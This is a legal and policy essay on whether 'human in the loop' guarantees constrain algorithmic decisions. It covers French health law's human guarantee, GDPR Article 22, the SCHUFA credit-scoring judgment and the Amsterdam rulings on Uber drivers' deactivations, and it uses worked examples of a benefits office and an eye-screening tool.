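# Whether a "human in the loop" guarantee can constrain algorithmic decisions in law, and what human intervention it requires

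## What it means to guarantee human intervention in an algorithmic decision

A guarantee of human intervention is a legal promise that an algorithm will not make an important decision about a person unless a human takes part. Legislators have applied such guarantees to decisions on welfare benefits, credit, hiring and medical care. French health law calls this a "human guarantee" (*garantie humaine*), the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) provides a right to "human intervention", and the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires "human oversight". Engineers and many lawyers speak more loosely of a "human in the loop". The idea entered French law in 1978, but lawyers still disagree about when the human must take part and what they should contribute. An organisation can also comply fully with the guarantee without changing the outcome for the people affected.

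### A benefits office with 2,000 flags a day

Imagine a public benefits office that pays an allowance to several hundred thousand people. A computer model reviews the claims every night. Each working day it flags 2,000 of them for suspension on suspicion of error or fraud, and four staff members check those flags.

The model gives each claim a *score*, say between 0 and 1, for how closely it resembles earlier claims that investigators found to be wrong. A claim goes on the list only if its score is above a *threshold*, say 0.8, that someone at the office has picked. The threshold is a policy choice, because lowering it catches more wrongful payments but also puts more people who have done nothing wrong under suspicion. Beside each claim on the list, the screen shows a *recommendation*, "suspend", and the *decision* is the step that stops the money.

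The system is decision support if the money stops only when an officer confirms, but the decision is automated if the money stops as soon as the score passes 0.8. This distinction is less secure when officers have little time to review each claim. If four officers share 2,000 claims in a working day of seven and a half hours, each has 500 claims and 54 seconds per claim, with no breaks. An officer who takes ten minutes to open the file, compare the income records and perhaps ring the claimant can review 45 claims a day, so four officers can review 180, or nine per cent of the list. Giving every claim ten minutes would take 45 officers.

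The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU institutions' own use of personal data, says in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a process becomes equivalent to an automated one when the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. Some writers call this "quasi-automation". One example is a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say but frequently followed the tool. Their agreement alone is weak evidence of quasi-automation, since officers would also agree often with a tool that was usually right. Still, where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the organisation should follow the EDPS's advice to presume that the system is deciding and oversee it accordingly.

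### Where a person can stand

The European Commission's 2020 white paper on artificial intelligence, which preceded the AI Act, described four points at which people can oversee an AI system, all of which exist at the benefits office.

- **At design.** People build limits into the system beforehand. The Commission's example is a driverless car that stops when poor visibility makes its sensors unreliable. The office could forbid the system to flag anyone whose only irregularity is a missing document, or cap the daily list at what four people can read.
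- **In each decision.** No output takes effect until a person has reviewed and validated it. Here the Commission's own example is the refusal of social security benefits.
- **Watching over many decisions.** The system runs while a person monitors it and can switch it off. A supervisor might notice that the flags have doubled overnight, or that most of them come from one district, and halt the batch.
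- **In review afterwards.** The output takes effect at once and a person can reconsider it later, as with a refused credit card. At the office, a claimant whose money has stopped asks an officer to look again.

A human is *in the loop* when no decision takes effect until a person has acted on it, and *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in, though usage varies. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), an American law review article, defines the human in the loop as an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision. This definition covers some people whom others would call on the loop. It also deliberately includes people who rubber-stamp decisions, because legislators so often put people in that position. EU policy papers also use "human-in-command" for authority over whether and how to use a system at all. EU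 statutes use different terms again. *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto, Verfassungsblog, 2025) distinguishes the supervision that the AI Act requires from intervention under the GDPR and from the staff review of complaints that online platforms must provide.

The EDPS regards oversight during operation as potentially the most consequential, because a person can still step in before anyone suffers harm. By contrast, a claimant who lives from one payment to the next and wins a later review after six weeks has already gone six weeks without money. But an officer in the loop can do only as much as the design allows, and whoever set the threshold at 0.8 also set the officer's 54 seconds. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, includes a maximum workload for each shift and a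 rule that operators do nothing else while they review. It also treats a system's design as deficient if the system needs frequent human intervention to avoid harmful outcomes, and requires the institution to deal with the risks before putting the system into use. Under that condition, the benefits office would have to repair the model or shorten the list before hiring anyone.

### What the person is there to supply

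Legislators who require a human in the loop seldom state what role that person should serve. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles. The ones that matter most to a claimant are correcting errors, considering individual circumstances, bearing responsibility for the decision and treating the claimant with respect.

The most obvious purpose of human intervention is to correct errors. Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system called MIDAS that flagged people for fraud and sent questionnaires to mailboxes many of them did not check. If they didn't answer, the system began to take money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. A later audit found that 93 per cent of these fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44 per cent where a human reviewer had taken part. The reviewers may not explain the whole difference, because the two groups of cases may have differed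 in other ways, and 44 per cent is still a dreadful error rate for accusations of fraud. After a class action, the state committed to involving a person in every fraud determination.

A system can also be right about most cases and wrong about a particular one. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a medical risk estimate that assumes blood transfusions are available, when the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who will refuse them. In the benefits office, the exception might be a claimant whose employer reported three months' wages in one month. Judging an individual case takes knowledge that is often missing from the file, so the officer has to go and get it. But officers who tailor every decision lose the consistency that made a common rule attractive.

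Somebody should also be able to answer for the result, which can mean giving the claimant reasons or bearing responsibility if the suspension was wrong. Crootof and colleagues treat these as separate roles, and different people can fill them. For example, a press officer can explain a decision she had no part in, while a junior clerk takes the blame for it even though he had no power to change it.

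Respect for the person affected is the hardest to define. On the strong view, a decision is more humane simply because a human made it. On a more modest view, the human helps by doing something, such as listening to the claimant or making it possible to contest the outcome. The modest view seems easier to defend, because a claimant seems to gain little, if any, dignity from 54 seconds of attention by a stranger who never speaks to her. Koulu (2020), in *Human Control over Automation*, reports a related argument from political philosophy that a decision procedure is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it. She observes that legal writers tend to treat human control as indisputably necessary without arguing for it at length.

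The remaining roles have less to do with the claimant. A person can serve as a backstop when the system fails, slow down a process that runs too fast, preserve a job, or help users deal with awkward software. A person can also be there simply to show that the organisation has done something, and Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop currently serve this purpose.

One officer can rarely do all this, because the roles require different powers. To correct errors, she must be able to change the result. To explain the result, she needs to understand how the system reached it but doesn't need the power to alter it, and to absorb blame she only needs to be present. The officers also lack the time to fill every role. If the four of them interview claimants properly, they reach a small fraction of the list of 2,000, and errors in the rest go through. If they scan the whole list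 for obvious mistakes, they have no time to hear claimants. An office could divide the work, with a statistician testing the model for errors, caseworkers hearing claimants and a named manager answering for the suspensions. A statute that requires only "human intervention" leaves that choice to the office. Schwemer and Koivisto find the same gap across EU law, where it is unclear whether human involvement should be measured by the rate of errors or by something else.

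### From the French law of 1978 to the GDPR

The legal idea predates most of the technology to which courts now apply it. The Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977) is the final text of the bill that became the French data protection law of January 1978. Article 2 barred courts from basing any decision that involved an appraisal of human conduct on automated processing that defined the person's profile or personality. For administrative and private decisions, such processing could not be the *sole* basis, so an official could rely on a profile as long as something else counted too. Article 3 gave people a right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

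*Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) traces the rule from French law into EU law. Only a few countries, including Portugal and Spain, had adopted anything similar before the EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995. The European Commission's first draft, in 1990, stayed close to the French wording on administrative and private decisions. A 1992 draft narrowed the right to decisions that adversely affected a person. The final version, Article 15, covered decisions that had legal or otherwise significant effects and were based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate things like a person's creditworthiness or conduct. The directive did not adopt France's stricter rule for courts.

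The Commission gave two reasons. In 1990 it worried that people would lose their say if institutions made decisions based solely on a "data shadow", the image of a person in their records. In 1992 it added that a computer's result looks so objective that a human decision-maker "may attach too much weight" to it. Unlike the first problem, which arises when no human is involved, this one arises when a human defers to the computer. It is the more likely problem at the benefits office, and a rule against *solely* automated decisions does not obviously cover it.

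Bygrave tried to close that gap by interpretation. If "solely" were read strictly, the rule would never apply, because people write every program and so have some part in every decision. He took it to cover any case in which nobody actively exercises real influence on the outcome, even if the decision is formally made in a person's name. On that reading, an officer who clicks "confirm" 500 times a day is producing solely automated decisions. He was still not optimistic about the article. The right applied only if four conditions all held, and he compared it to a house of cards. For instance, it was uncertain whether refusing a pension on income and assets alone evaluated "personal aspects" of the applicant, though he thought there were solid grounds for saying it did. Even a person who successfully invoked the right could only oblige the controller, the body that decides why and how personal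 data are processed, to review its criteria critically, not to change them.

Where an exception allowed automation, the only safeguard the directive named was a chance for people to put their point of view. Article 22 of the GDPR, which the EU adopted in 2016 to replace the directive's rule, explicitly added human intervention. France has kept its own rule. According to Barot (2024), in *Human supervision, hybrid decisions*, written for the research laboratory of the French data protection authority, the current version rules out judicial decisions based on automated processing. It requires human intervention in other decisions with a notable impact on a person's life, except individual administrative decisions. Suspending a benefit is an individual administrative decision, so on this point the 1978 rule was stricter for a French benefits office than the current one.

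### Two senses of "constrain"

A guarantee *constrains in law* if breaking it makes a decision unlawful or costly, as when a court annuls the suspension or a regulator fines the office. A guarantee *constrains in fact* if it changes outcomes, so that some claimants keep money they would otherwise have lost, or the reverse.

A legal duty to involve a human can exist without human review that affects outcomes, and vice versa. If the statute requires only an officer's signature, the office can comply by having each officer click through 500 cases, and the same 2,000 people on the list lose their benefits. An office with no legal duty might still require a ten-minute review before suspending anyone's benefits, which would change what happens to nearly everyone on the list.

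Constraint in fact is also a more neutral idea than effectiveness. The EDPS calls oversight effective when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. But Barot points out that reviewers can make things worse by accepting suggestions blindly or by rejecting them on principle. An officer who spares the claimants who write good letters and suspends the rest changes outcomes, but few people would want a law to guarantee that kind of intervention.

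The number of times reviewers override a recommendation is not enough to show whether a guarantee constrains decisions in practice. Suppose the four officers override 40 recommendations in a day and are right every time. If 50 of the 2,000 flags were mistaken, they have caught most of the mistakes, but if 600 were, 560 people have wrongly lost their benefits with an officer's approval, and the records would look the same in both cases. It therefore helps to test the reviewers directly. The EDPS checklist suggests adding known anomalies to the queue, where this harms nobody, and measuring how accurately and quickly the operators respond. But an office that must spend ten minutes on every flag may also raise its threshold to shorten the list, and neither this test nor a count of overrides would cover the people who are no longer flagged.

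## The French "human guarantee" in health care: supervision at the design stage and in use

Under the French "human guarantee", people supervise an algorithm at chosen points, both while its makers design it and while doctors use it, without checking every result. David Gruson proposed the idea in 2017, soon after he left the Fédération hospitalière de France, the French hospital federation. His new group, Ethik-IA, brought together health professionals and people who worked on medical algorithms. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Intelligence artificielle et santé* placed the group in a narrow gap between total deregulation and extreme caution.

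### A principle meant to be light

In October 2018, Gruson explained his reasoning to members of parliament preparing to revise France's bioethics law. He ranked too little innovation as the first ethical risk (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 38*, 2018). He gave the example of chronic kidney failure, for which French funding rules favoured dialysis in specialised centres three times a week, although home dialysis or a transplant was often better for the patient. A simple comparison of regional data could have exposed the problem. He ranked over-regulation second because it would drive patients towards foreign tools that French and European rules did not cover.

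Gruson put the risks of AI itself third. If an algorithm recommends a treatment with 99 per cent certainty, based on hundreds of thousands of cases, he said, the doctor may become a button-pusher, "not in law but in fact". Patients' consent could weaken in the same way if, like Netflix viewers, they remain free to refuse a suggestion but seldom do. He also worried that learning systems discard outliers, which in medicine are people.

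He asked for very little legislation, which fits that ranking. Ethik-IA wanted the law to do two things: require doctors to tell patients in advance about algorithmic help with a diagnosis, and recognise a principle of human guarantee that allowed "a certain degree" of human supervision.

The national ethics committee, the CCNE, relayed both proposals in its opinion 129 of September 2018, and Gruson also finds the principle in opinion 130. Opinion 129 was not an independent assessment of his idea, because he and the computer scientist Claude Kirchner had led the working group that supplied much of what it says about AI.

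The human guarantee later gained recognition abroad. In his 2022 article *Pilotage par les données et l'IA en santé*, Gruson lists the World Health Organization's guidance of June 2021, which uses the term "human warranty", the European Commission's 2020 white paper, and Article 14 of what was then the draft AI Act, and he treats all three as statements of one principle. They overlap, but the white paper's options included having a person validate each decision before it takes effect, which is much stricter than supervision at a few points.

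### Critical points and colleges

Gruson wants people to supervise "upstream and downstream" of the algorithm, at critical points that professionals, patients and designers identify together. He thinks supervision at every step would block innovation. The critical points differ from tool to tool, so someone has to map them each time. Ethik-IA tried this with the Imagine institute at the Necker hospital in Paris, drafting a prototype guide to the sensitive points in using AI on genomic data. The Haute Autorité de santé (HAS), the public body that assesses medical products and certifies hospitals, would then spread good practice through recommendations.

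Gruson described the two halves of the scheme at a second hearing in September 2019, which the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 30* (2019) records. For the design stage, he relied mostly on existing law. The EU's Court of Justice had held in December 2017 that software that helps doctors prescribe is a medical device. He took this to mean that a diagnostic algorithm must pass the same checks as any other device before it goes on sale, including tests of whether its makers can explain it.

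For algorithms already in use, he proposed a "human guarantee college", in which a large hospital such as the Pitié-Salpêtrière in Paris would bring together doctors, other care staff and patients. The college would receive reports of adverse events, selected by medical severity or risk factors. Every two or three months it would also review 20 or 30 files that the AI had handled, some of them chosen at random, and ask what staff would have done without the AI.

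He offered this partly as an answer to the complaint that nobody can see inside a learning algorithm. He told the committee that he did not know how his car worked either, but he could tell when it had stopped working. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because a driver notices a breakdown at once, whereas a patient whose scan an algorithm misread may not notice any harm for years and may never connect it to the scan. If anything, this difference is the best argument for a college, because somebody has to look for errors that patients would not notice.

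### An eye-screening tool, from design to review

One of Gruson's examples was diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised its first image-recognition algorithm for the disease in April 2018. Suppose a French hospital buys such a tool. A nurse photographs the back of each patient's eye and the software scores the image. Patients who score above a threshold see an ophthalmologist, and the others return in a year. In two months the tool refers 600 of 3,000 patients and clears the other 2,400.

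By then, the manufacturer has picked the training images and decided how much damage counts as disease. The hospital decides which patients to screen, which camera to use, and what happens to patients the tool clears. Under Gruson's scheme, ophthalmologists, patients and the manufacturer would look for the critical points before the tool was used on any patient.

An obvious question for the group is where to set the threshold, which trades needless referrals against missed disease. Patients may weigh those errors quite differently from a department with a long waiting list. The group could also insist that a person look at every blurred image, or that anyone who reports a change in vision see a doctor whatever the score. These choices would affect every later patient and take little effort to make at this stage.

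Suppose that 2 per cent of the patients whom the tool clears, or 48 people every two months, do have the disease. If the college draws 30 of the 2,400 cleared files at random, it will find 0.6 missed cases on average, and none at 55 per cent of its meetings. Over six meetings in a year it has a 97 per cent chance of seeing at least one, so it would learn that the tool misses people but would struggle to learn much more. If a software update doubled the error rate to 4 per cent, the college would still find nothing at 29 per cent of its meetings, and it could not infer from one or two missed cases at the others that anything had changed.

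The college is more likely to find errors if it chooses files by risk. At the 2019 hearing, the MP Anne-France Brunet asked whether the college could be a safeguard when hospitals use algorithms on groups whom the designers had left out of the data. It could be, if it deliberately drew files from those groups. The members would also need to read the images before seeing the software's score, because otherwise they could not really say what they would have done without it.

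If the college finds one of the 48, the hospital can call that patient back, which may save her sight. The other 47 benefit only if the hospital then re-reads the cleared images or changes the threshold. The college can recommend either step, or ask for the tool to be switched off. But in Gruson's description it has no power to bind the hospital's management, and only the manufacturer can alter the model. How far a college can constrain the tool's use therefore depends on the authority the hospital chooses to give it.

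### What Article L. 4001-3 requires

Article 17 of the August 2021 bioethics law added Article L. 4001-3 to the public health code. The new article does not contain the words "human guarantee". It applies when a health professional decides to use a medical device for prevention, diagnosis or care and the device's algorithm learned from massive data. It does not cover algorithms that follow hand-written rules or software that is not a medical device. Thibault Bazin, another MP at the 2019 hearing, had already regretted that the bill was limited to massive data when AI takes so many forms.

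One way to test the article is to imagine a clinic that treats patients based on the software's result without a doctor checking it. The table shows what each duty would require of that clinic.

| Duty in Article L. 4001-3 | Who bears it | How the unchecked clinic could comply |
|---|---|---|
| Make sure that the patient has been told of the tool and, where applicable, of the resulting interpretation | The professional who decides to use the tool | Give the patient a notice and send the result |
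| Tell the professionals concerned that the tool is in use | Not specified | Send them a message |
| Give those professionals access to the patient's data and the results | Not specified | Give them a login, which they need never use |
| Make sure that users can get an explanation of how the tool works | The designers | Supply a clear manual |

The clinic can meet all four duties. The wording of the first gives the most support for a human role, because it implies that a professional decides to use the tool and that somebody passes on an "interpretation". But the professional could decide to use the tool and then accept whatever it produced, and the interpretation could be the software's own. The other duties make it possible for a doctor to intervene, since a doctor could hardly disagree sensibly with the tool without access to the data and some grasp of how it works. But none of them obliges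 a doctor to look at a result, approve it or change it.

An earlier amendment by the bill's rapporteur, *Amendement n° 1469* (Berta, 2020), required a record of what the algorithm had done and of the data it had used. The enacted duties do not include this requirement, and without those records a college has little to re-examine. *Amendement n° 1042* (Berta, 2021) had professionals make sure that patients were informed "beforehand". The enacted sentence, as Gruson quotes it, omits that word, so it is looser about when patients must be told.

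None of these duties carries its own penalty, so a patient would have to rely on general law, for instance by suing over a failure to inform. In February 2026, four and a half years after the law passed, the HAS and the data protection authority (CNIL) noted that officials were still drafting the implementing rules. The two bodies urged hospitals and doctors to act as though the rules were already in place.

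Some lawyers read the article more generously. In Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Quelle responsabilité pour le médecin*, Cécile Théard-Jallu takes it to enshrine the human guarantee, so that a human "keeps control over the machine" and stays central to the decision. That is a fair account of what the government wanted, since the bill's explanatory memorandum spoke of guaranteeing a human intervention. But she describes the same duties, which concern information, access and explanation.

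### Gruson's reply, and who gains from the principle

Gruson acknowledges that the phrase "human guarantee" is missing from the statute. He argues that a general ethical principle belongs in the explanatory memorandum and the impact assessment, where the phrase does appear, while the statute puts the principle into practice through particular duties. This is not unusual in legal drafting. A statute can protect privacy through rules on passwords and storage periods without using the word "privacy".

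The particular duties must together satisfy the principle, which Gruson divides into information for patients and human supervision. The article clearly provides for the first. He concedes that Parliament's terms for the second are "less precisely defined", and cites the professionals' access to results and the designers' duty to explain, which are conditions for supervision. He nevertheless writes that Article 17 "imposes" human supervision of the tool in real use, with traceability overseen by the HAS and the CNIL, but the clauses he quotes do not support that. In 2019, Bazin had already wondered whether the article matched the importance that the ethics committees had given to the subject.

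Allouche's master's dissertation, *Le principe de garantie humaine du numérique en santé*, similarly finds the principle necessary but insufficient, drawing on questions to tool designers and health professionals. Allouche is a sympathetic reader who thanks Gruson in the acknowledgements as someone who inspires vocations.

Gruson also had an interest in hospitals believing that the law demands a human guarantee. He told the 2019 hearing that he had joined Jouve, a French company with its own data centres. By 2022 he ran the health programme at Luminess, which digitised hospitals' records and helped them plan their use of AI, including a strand on "positive ethical regulation". In the article that describes this work, he writes that health technology firms will have to commit to the human guarantee. He was open about these posts, and they don't make him wrong, but they are a reason to check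 his account of the law against the text.

The same caution applies to anyone who promotes a conformity label, because whoever sells or awards it profits from the belief that the law requires it. A certificate that a hospital has a college also does not show that the college ever changed a threshold or called a patient back. Still, a small practice that cannot test software would find a label useful. Serge Uzan, then vice-president of the national medical council, made a good case for some kind of certificate when he told MPs that the great majority of doctors would be unable to explain an algorithm to a patient, so someone had to vouch for it first, as happens with medicines.

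### The 2026 guide and the review of each decision

French law does require human involvement in individual medical decisions, but on other grounds. The HAS and the CNIL have now gathered the rules in a joint guide. They consulted on a draft from 5 March to 16 April 2026, according to AP-HP's *Guide HAS/CNIL* (2026), a notice from the Paris public hospitals, and published the final version on 27 November. Its eleven practical sheets cover any AI system used in care, whether or not it is a medical device, according to Teston (2026) in *IA en santé*. The guide adds no obligations, and Frapin (2026), in *IA en santé*, says it clarifies rules that had been scattered over several texts. One of these rules requires doctors in private practice to validate each decision made with an AI tool's help, as Loupia (2026) reports in *La HAS et la CNIL listent les obligations des cabinets médicaux*.

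Renner, Valois and colleagues (2026) argue in their February draft, *Accompagner le bon usage des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle en contexte de soins*, that the law requires the professional in charge of the patient to supervise every care decision that uses AI. The GDPR bars significant decisions without meaningful human involvement unless an exception applies. They think no exception applies in health care, because no French or EU text authorises automated decisions there and consent is generally a poor basis for them. Under the public health code, a doctor also may not give up professional independence in any form. Their argument does not rely on Article L. 4001-3, which they cite in a different chapter, on informing patients.

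So the binding guarantee is stricter than the one Gruson designed. For decisions with a major effect on care, such as a result that leads to an invasive procedure, Renner and colleagues recommend that a person review every AI result. They accept lighter checks, aimed at sensitive or risky cases, only for non-clinical uses. Neither recommendation covers clinical uses with minor effects, and they admit that no standard yet exists for how to organise human control.

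The draft is more specific about who should check the output. When software writes the report of a consultation, a medical secretary who was not in the room should not validate it, because she cannot tell whether the software has made something up. This may be the most useful sentence in the draft, because it ties the human role to knowledge that the software's output cannot supply. A bare duty to "validate" would let anyone sign.

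To protect doctors' freedom to disagree with the tool, the draft also recommends a procedure for disagreements, which may include recording the reasons for any departure in the patient's file. Those records would help a hospital find the tool's faults. However, the recommendation could work against its purpose if doctors have to write an explanation only when they disagree, because a tired doctor would then have a reason to agree. The draft does encourage doctors to document all their decisions, and a hospital could avoid the problem by asking for a short reason either way.

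Renner and colleagues also include Gruson's downstream supervision, but spread it among bodies that hospitals already have. They recommend regular audits (especially of cases the AI missed), performance checks when the patient population changes, and a way to switch the tool off after a serious incident. They want hospitals to discuss AI in their medical and quality committees and in the commissions that represent patients. An audit, unlike a college that sees 30 files, can cover as many cases as the hospital is willing to pay for.

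Most of this is advice, but advice from these two bodies carries some weight. According to the draft, its standard recommendations may serve as a reference in an audit, a certification or a lawsuit. The HAS also certifies hospitals, and its criteria have included two on AI since September 2025. France has no special liability regime for medical AI, so under ordinary law professionals remain fully responsible for acts they perform with its help. Doctors therefore have a motive to check its results, though they may lack the time to do so.

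The hospital bought the eye-screening tool so that ophthalmologists would not have to review 2,400 healthy-looking eyes every two months, which takes 40 hours at one minute per image and 200 hours at five. Renner and colleagues find that having no professional review the cases that the AI marks as free of disease appears contrary to current rules. But because unreviewed screening might reach people whom no doctor now examines, they call for a democratic debate on whether to allow it. Their conditions would include a fixed limit on missed cases, continuous quality control, and work on whether the public fund for medical accidents should compensate patients whom the software wrongly cleared.

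## When the law treats a decision as solely automated

The French authorities' objection to leaving cleared eye scans unread rests largely on Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". The article applies to banks, employers and ride-hailing companies as well as hospitals. Decisions it covers need a special justification and carry special safeguards, while other decisions only have to satisfy the GDPR's general rules. A controller can move a decision outside the article's scope by placing a person between the algorithm and the outcome.

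### The three conditions

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first ruled on the scope of Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call *SCHUFA* after the German credit agency involved. It held that Article 22(1) applies only if three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects on the person or affects her "similarly significantly".

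The GDPR does not define "decision". Under Recital 71, in the regulation's explanatory preamble, a decision may include a "measure". The recital's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. The CJEU concluded that the concept is broad. At the benefits office, changing a claimant's status in a database would count as a decision if it stopped the next payment, even if nobody wrote to the claimant.

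Suspending a payment has a legal effect because the claimant is legally entitled to it. Refusing a loan does not change the applicant's legal position, so it must qualify as a similarly significant effect, as the recital's first example shows it can. The minimum for a similarly significant effect is less clear. An automated film recommendation surely falls below it, but preventing a driver from logging in to work for an afternoon is a closer case.

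Article 22 is wider than the 1995 directive's rule, which covered only processing meant to evaluate someone's personal aspects. Article 22 covers automated processing "including profiling", so profiling (using personal data to evaluate things like a person's work, health or reliability) is no longer required. Some doubt remains, because recital 71 still refers to decisions "evaluating personal aspects", and the CJEU relied on that description in SCHUFA.

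### The three exceptions

A controller may still take a solely automated decision in three situations:

- **Contract.** The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the controller.
- **Law.** EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.
- **Consent.** The person has explicitly agreed.

The benefits office could realistically use only the second exception. It has no contract with its claimants, and a claimant who needs the money for rent is hardly free to refuse consent. The second exception leaves public bodies considerable room because, under recital 71, a law may authorise automated decisions for monitoring fraud and tax evasion. But according to the CJEU, the authorising law must give people a right to human intervention and oblige the controller to minimise errors and prevent discrimination, and a state may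 not use the exception to permit profiling that breaches the GDPR's general principles.

Even where an exception applies, a controller may base an automated decision on health data or other sensitive data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. An office that pays disability benefits therefore has less freedom to automate than one that looks only at income.

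### Prohibition or right

For years lawyers disagreed about whether Article 22 bans automated decisions or only lets people object to them. The article gives a person a "right", and it is in the same chapter as rights that people must exercise, such as access to their data. This supports the second reading, under which a controller may automate decisions until somebody objects. If the article is a ban, a controller with no exception to rely on breaks the law with its first automated decision, even if nobody complains.

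Suppose the benefits office suspends all 2,000 flagged claims automatically, without an authorising law, and 100 claimants object. If Article 22 is a right to object, the office owes those 100 people a human decision and the other 1,900 suspensions stand. If it is a ban, all 2,000 suspensions are unlawful. The difference matters most for people who never learn that a computer stopped their money, since they have no reason to object.

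The best argument for the first reading is the word "right", and the best argument for the second is the rest of the article. People whose cases fall under the contract or consent exception can ask for human intervention afterwards. If everyone else could also only ask for it, the exceptions would make very little difference, and drafting them so carefully would be odd.

The CJEU took the second view, holding that Article 22 lays down "a prohibition in principle" and that a person does not need to invoke it individually. The German court had not asked this directly, but the CJEU relied on the answer later in the judgment, where it treated credit scoring of the kind at issue as forbidden unless an exception applied. So a data protection authority can act against an automated system even if none of the people affected has objected.

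### What a controller gains by adding a person

If a controller gives a human a real part in each decision, Article 22 no longer applies. The controller doesn't need one of the three exceptions, and it is free of the article's restriction on sensitive data, although the GDPR's general restriction remains. It also avoids the duties, which apply to solely automated decisions, to tell people that automated decision-making exists and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". The person affected loses the right to demand human intervention, on the assumption that a human has already intervened.

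The legislators presumably wanted this up to a point. If the officer really examines the claim, the claimant gets human review before the money stops. But involving an officer can also leave a person worse off. When a bank's software rejects an applicant under the contract exception, she can ask how the software works and ask a human to reconsider. She has neither right under Article 22 if an officer rejects her after a glance at the same score, even though the score may have decided the outcome in both cases.

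If 54 seconds per claim is enough to count as human involvement, the benefits office's four officers are enough to keep its decisions outside Article 22. Otherwise, the office must hire many more, shorten the list, or persuade the legislature to authorise automation. An office with a tight budget will therefore look for the cheapest human involvement that meets the legal test.

Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a note from a London barristers' chambers, observes that the word "solely" has long been a concern for this reason. Article 22 does not define human involvement, and Bygrave's test of real influence was only a scholar's interpretation of the old directive. Regulators have since worked out more detailed criteria. Courts have addressed the question through particular disputes, the most important of which involved a company that said it made no decisions.

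### SCHUFA: when a score is already a decision

SCHUFA sells German lenders and other businesses scores that estimate how likely a person is to, for example, repay a loan. It calculates a score by grouping the person with others who have similar characteristics and assuming she will behave as they have. After receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court papers call OQ. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong.

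SCHUFA told OQ her score and described its method in broad terms. It refused to disclose the factors it used or their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets, and added that its clients made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA in June 2020. OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

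The obvious reading, that only the bank takes a decision because it refuses the loan, would have left OQ unable to get an explanation of the logic behind her score. SCHUFA would not owe her one, because it would have taken no decision. The bank might owe her one but could not give it, because it generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

The CJEU found all three conditions met. It held that "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a calculation about someone's creditworthiness. It treated the processing as automated because the agency was plainly profiling people and the German court's question assumed automation. For the effect on OQ, it relied on the German court's finding that a low score leads a bank to refuse a consumer's loan in almost all cases. Where the recipient "draws strongly" on a score in this way, the CJEU held, producing the score is itself a decision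 under Article 22, because treating it as mere preparation would create a risk that the article could be circumvented.

The CJEU focused on the step that settled the outcome, even though a person acted after it. A bank therefore cannot take the score out of Article 22 by having an employee sign the refusal if that employee nearly always follows the score.

Still, the judgment gives limited guidance on human involvement. As a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks behave. Nobody knows whether it would still count if banks followed low scores in 70 per cent of cases instead of almost all. Nor did the CJEU explain how to treat a bank that reviews every application properly and agrees with the score 97 per cent of the time because the score is good. Its results would look the same as those of a bank whose staff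 never open the file. If "draws strongly" means only that the outcomes match, careful review would not take the score out of Article 22. If it means that staff rely on the score, someone has to find out how they actually review applications.

How far the reasoning in SCHUFA applies within a single organisation is also uncertain. The CJEU stressed that three parties were involved and that the bank had no access to the agency's knowledge. A benefits office that builds its own model, by contrast, holds both the score and the file. A claimant could argue that the nightly flag is already the decision, since it plays the determining role when officers confirm nearly every one. The office could reply that the flag is internal and that SCHUFA concerned outside suppliers. The claimant's argument seems stronger to me, because a flag can determine the outcome regardless of who calculated it, but the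 CJEU did not have to decide the point.

Another difficulty is deciding whether SCHUFA or the bank should supply the human. A SCHUFA employee can correct a score but cannot grant a loan, while a bank clerk can grant the loan but cannot explain or correct the score.

The CJEU sent the case back to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law supplied an exception, the law firm Michalsons notes, so SCHUFA did not automatically lose. The Wiesbaden judges had already expressed serious doubts, because the German provision regulated how businesses use scores, not how agencies produce them.

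### The Amsterdam ruling on Uber's reviewers

Eight months before SCHUFA, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal dealt with the more familiar arrangement, in which the company that runs the algorithm also employs the reviewers. Uber had told a group of drivers that it was deactivating their accounts for alleged fraud. They could no longer work through the app and lost significant income, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of one of the rulings. The drivers asked Uber for information about their personal data, including how it had reached these decisions.

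Article 22 mattered here for the same reason as in SCHUFA, because drivers are entitled to information about the logic of a decision only if it was solely automated. Uber replied that humans in the loop had checked the algorithm's findings. The court of first instance accepted this, but the appeal court rejected it on 4 April 2023, finding on the facts that the reviews were not much more than "a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court Chambers, another set of London barristers.

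The ruling was one of three that day against Uber and a rival, Ola. The court granted most of the drivers' requests for information in the three cases, according to Metikoš's Dutch legal commentary *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023). The court also refused to let the companies use trade secrets to withhold what drivers needed to understand the decisions, according to *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), a summary by Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions.

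In October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to carry out the April decision, plus €4,000 for each further day it did not comply. Eurofound traces that order to the dismissal of two drivers, one from Portugal and one from the United Kingdom.

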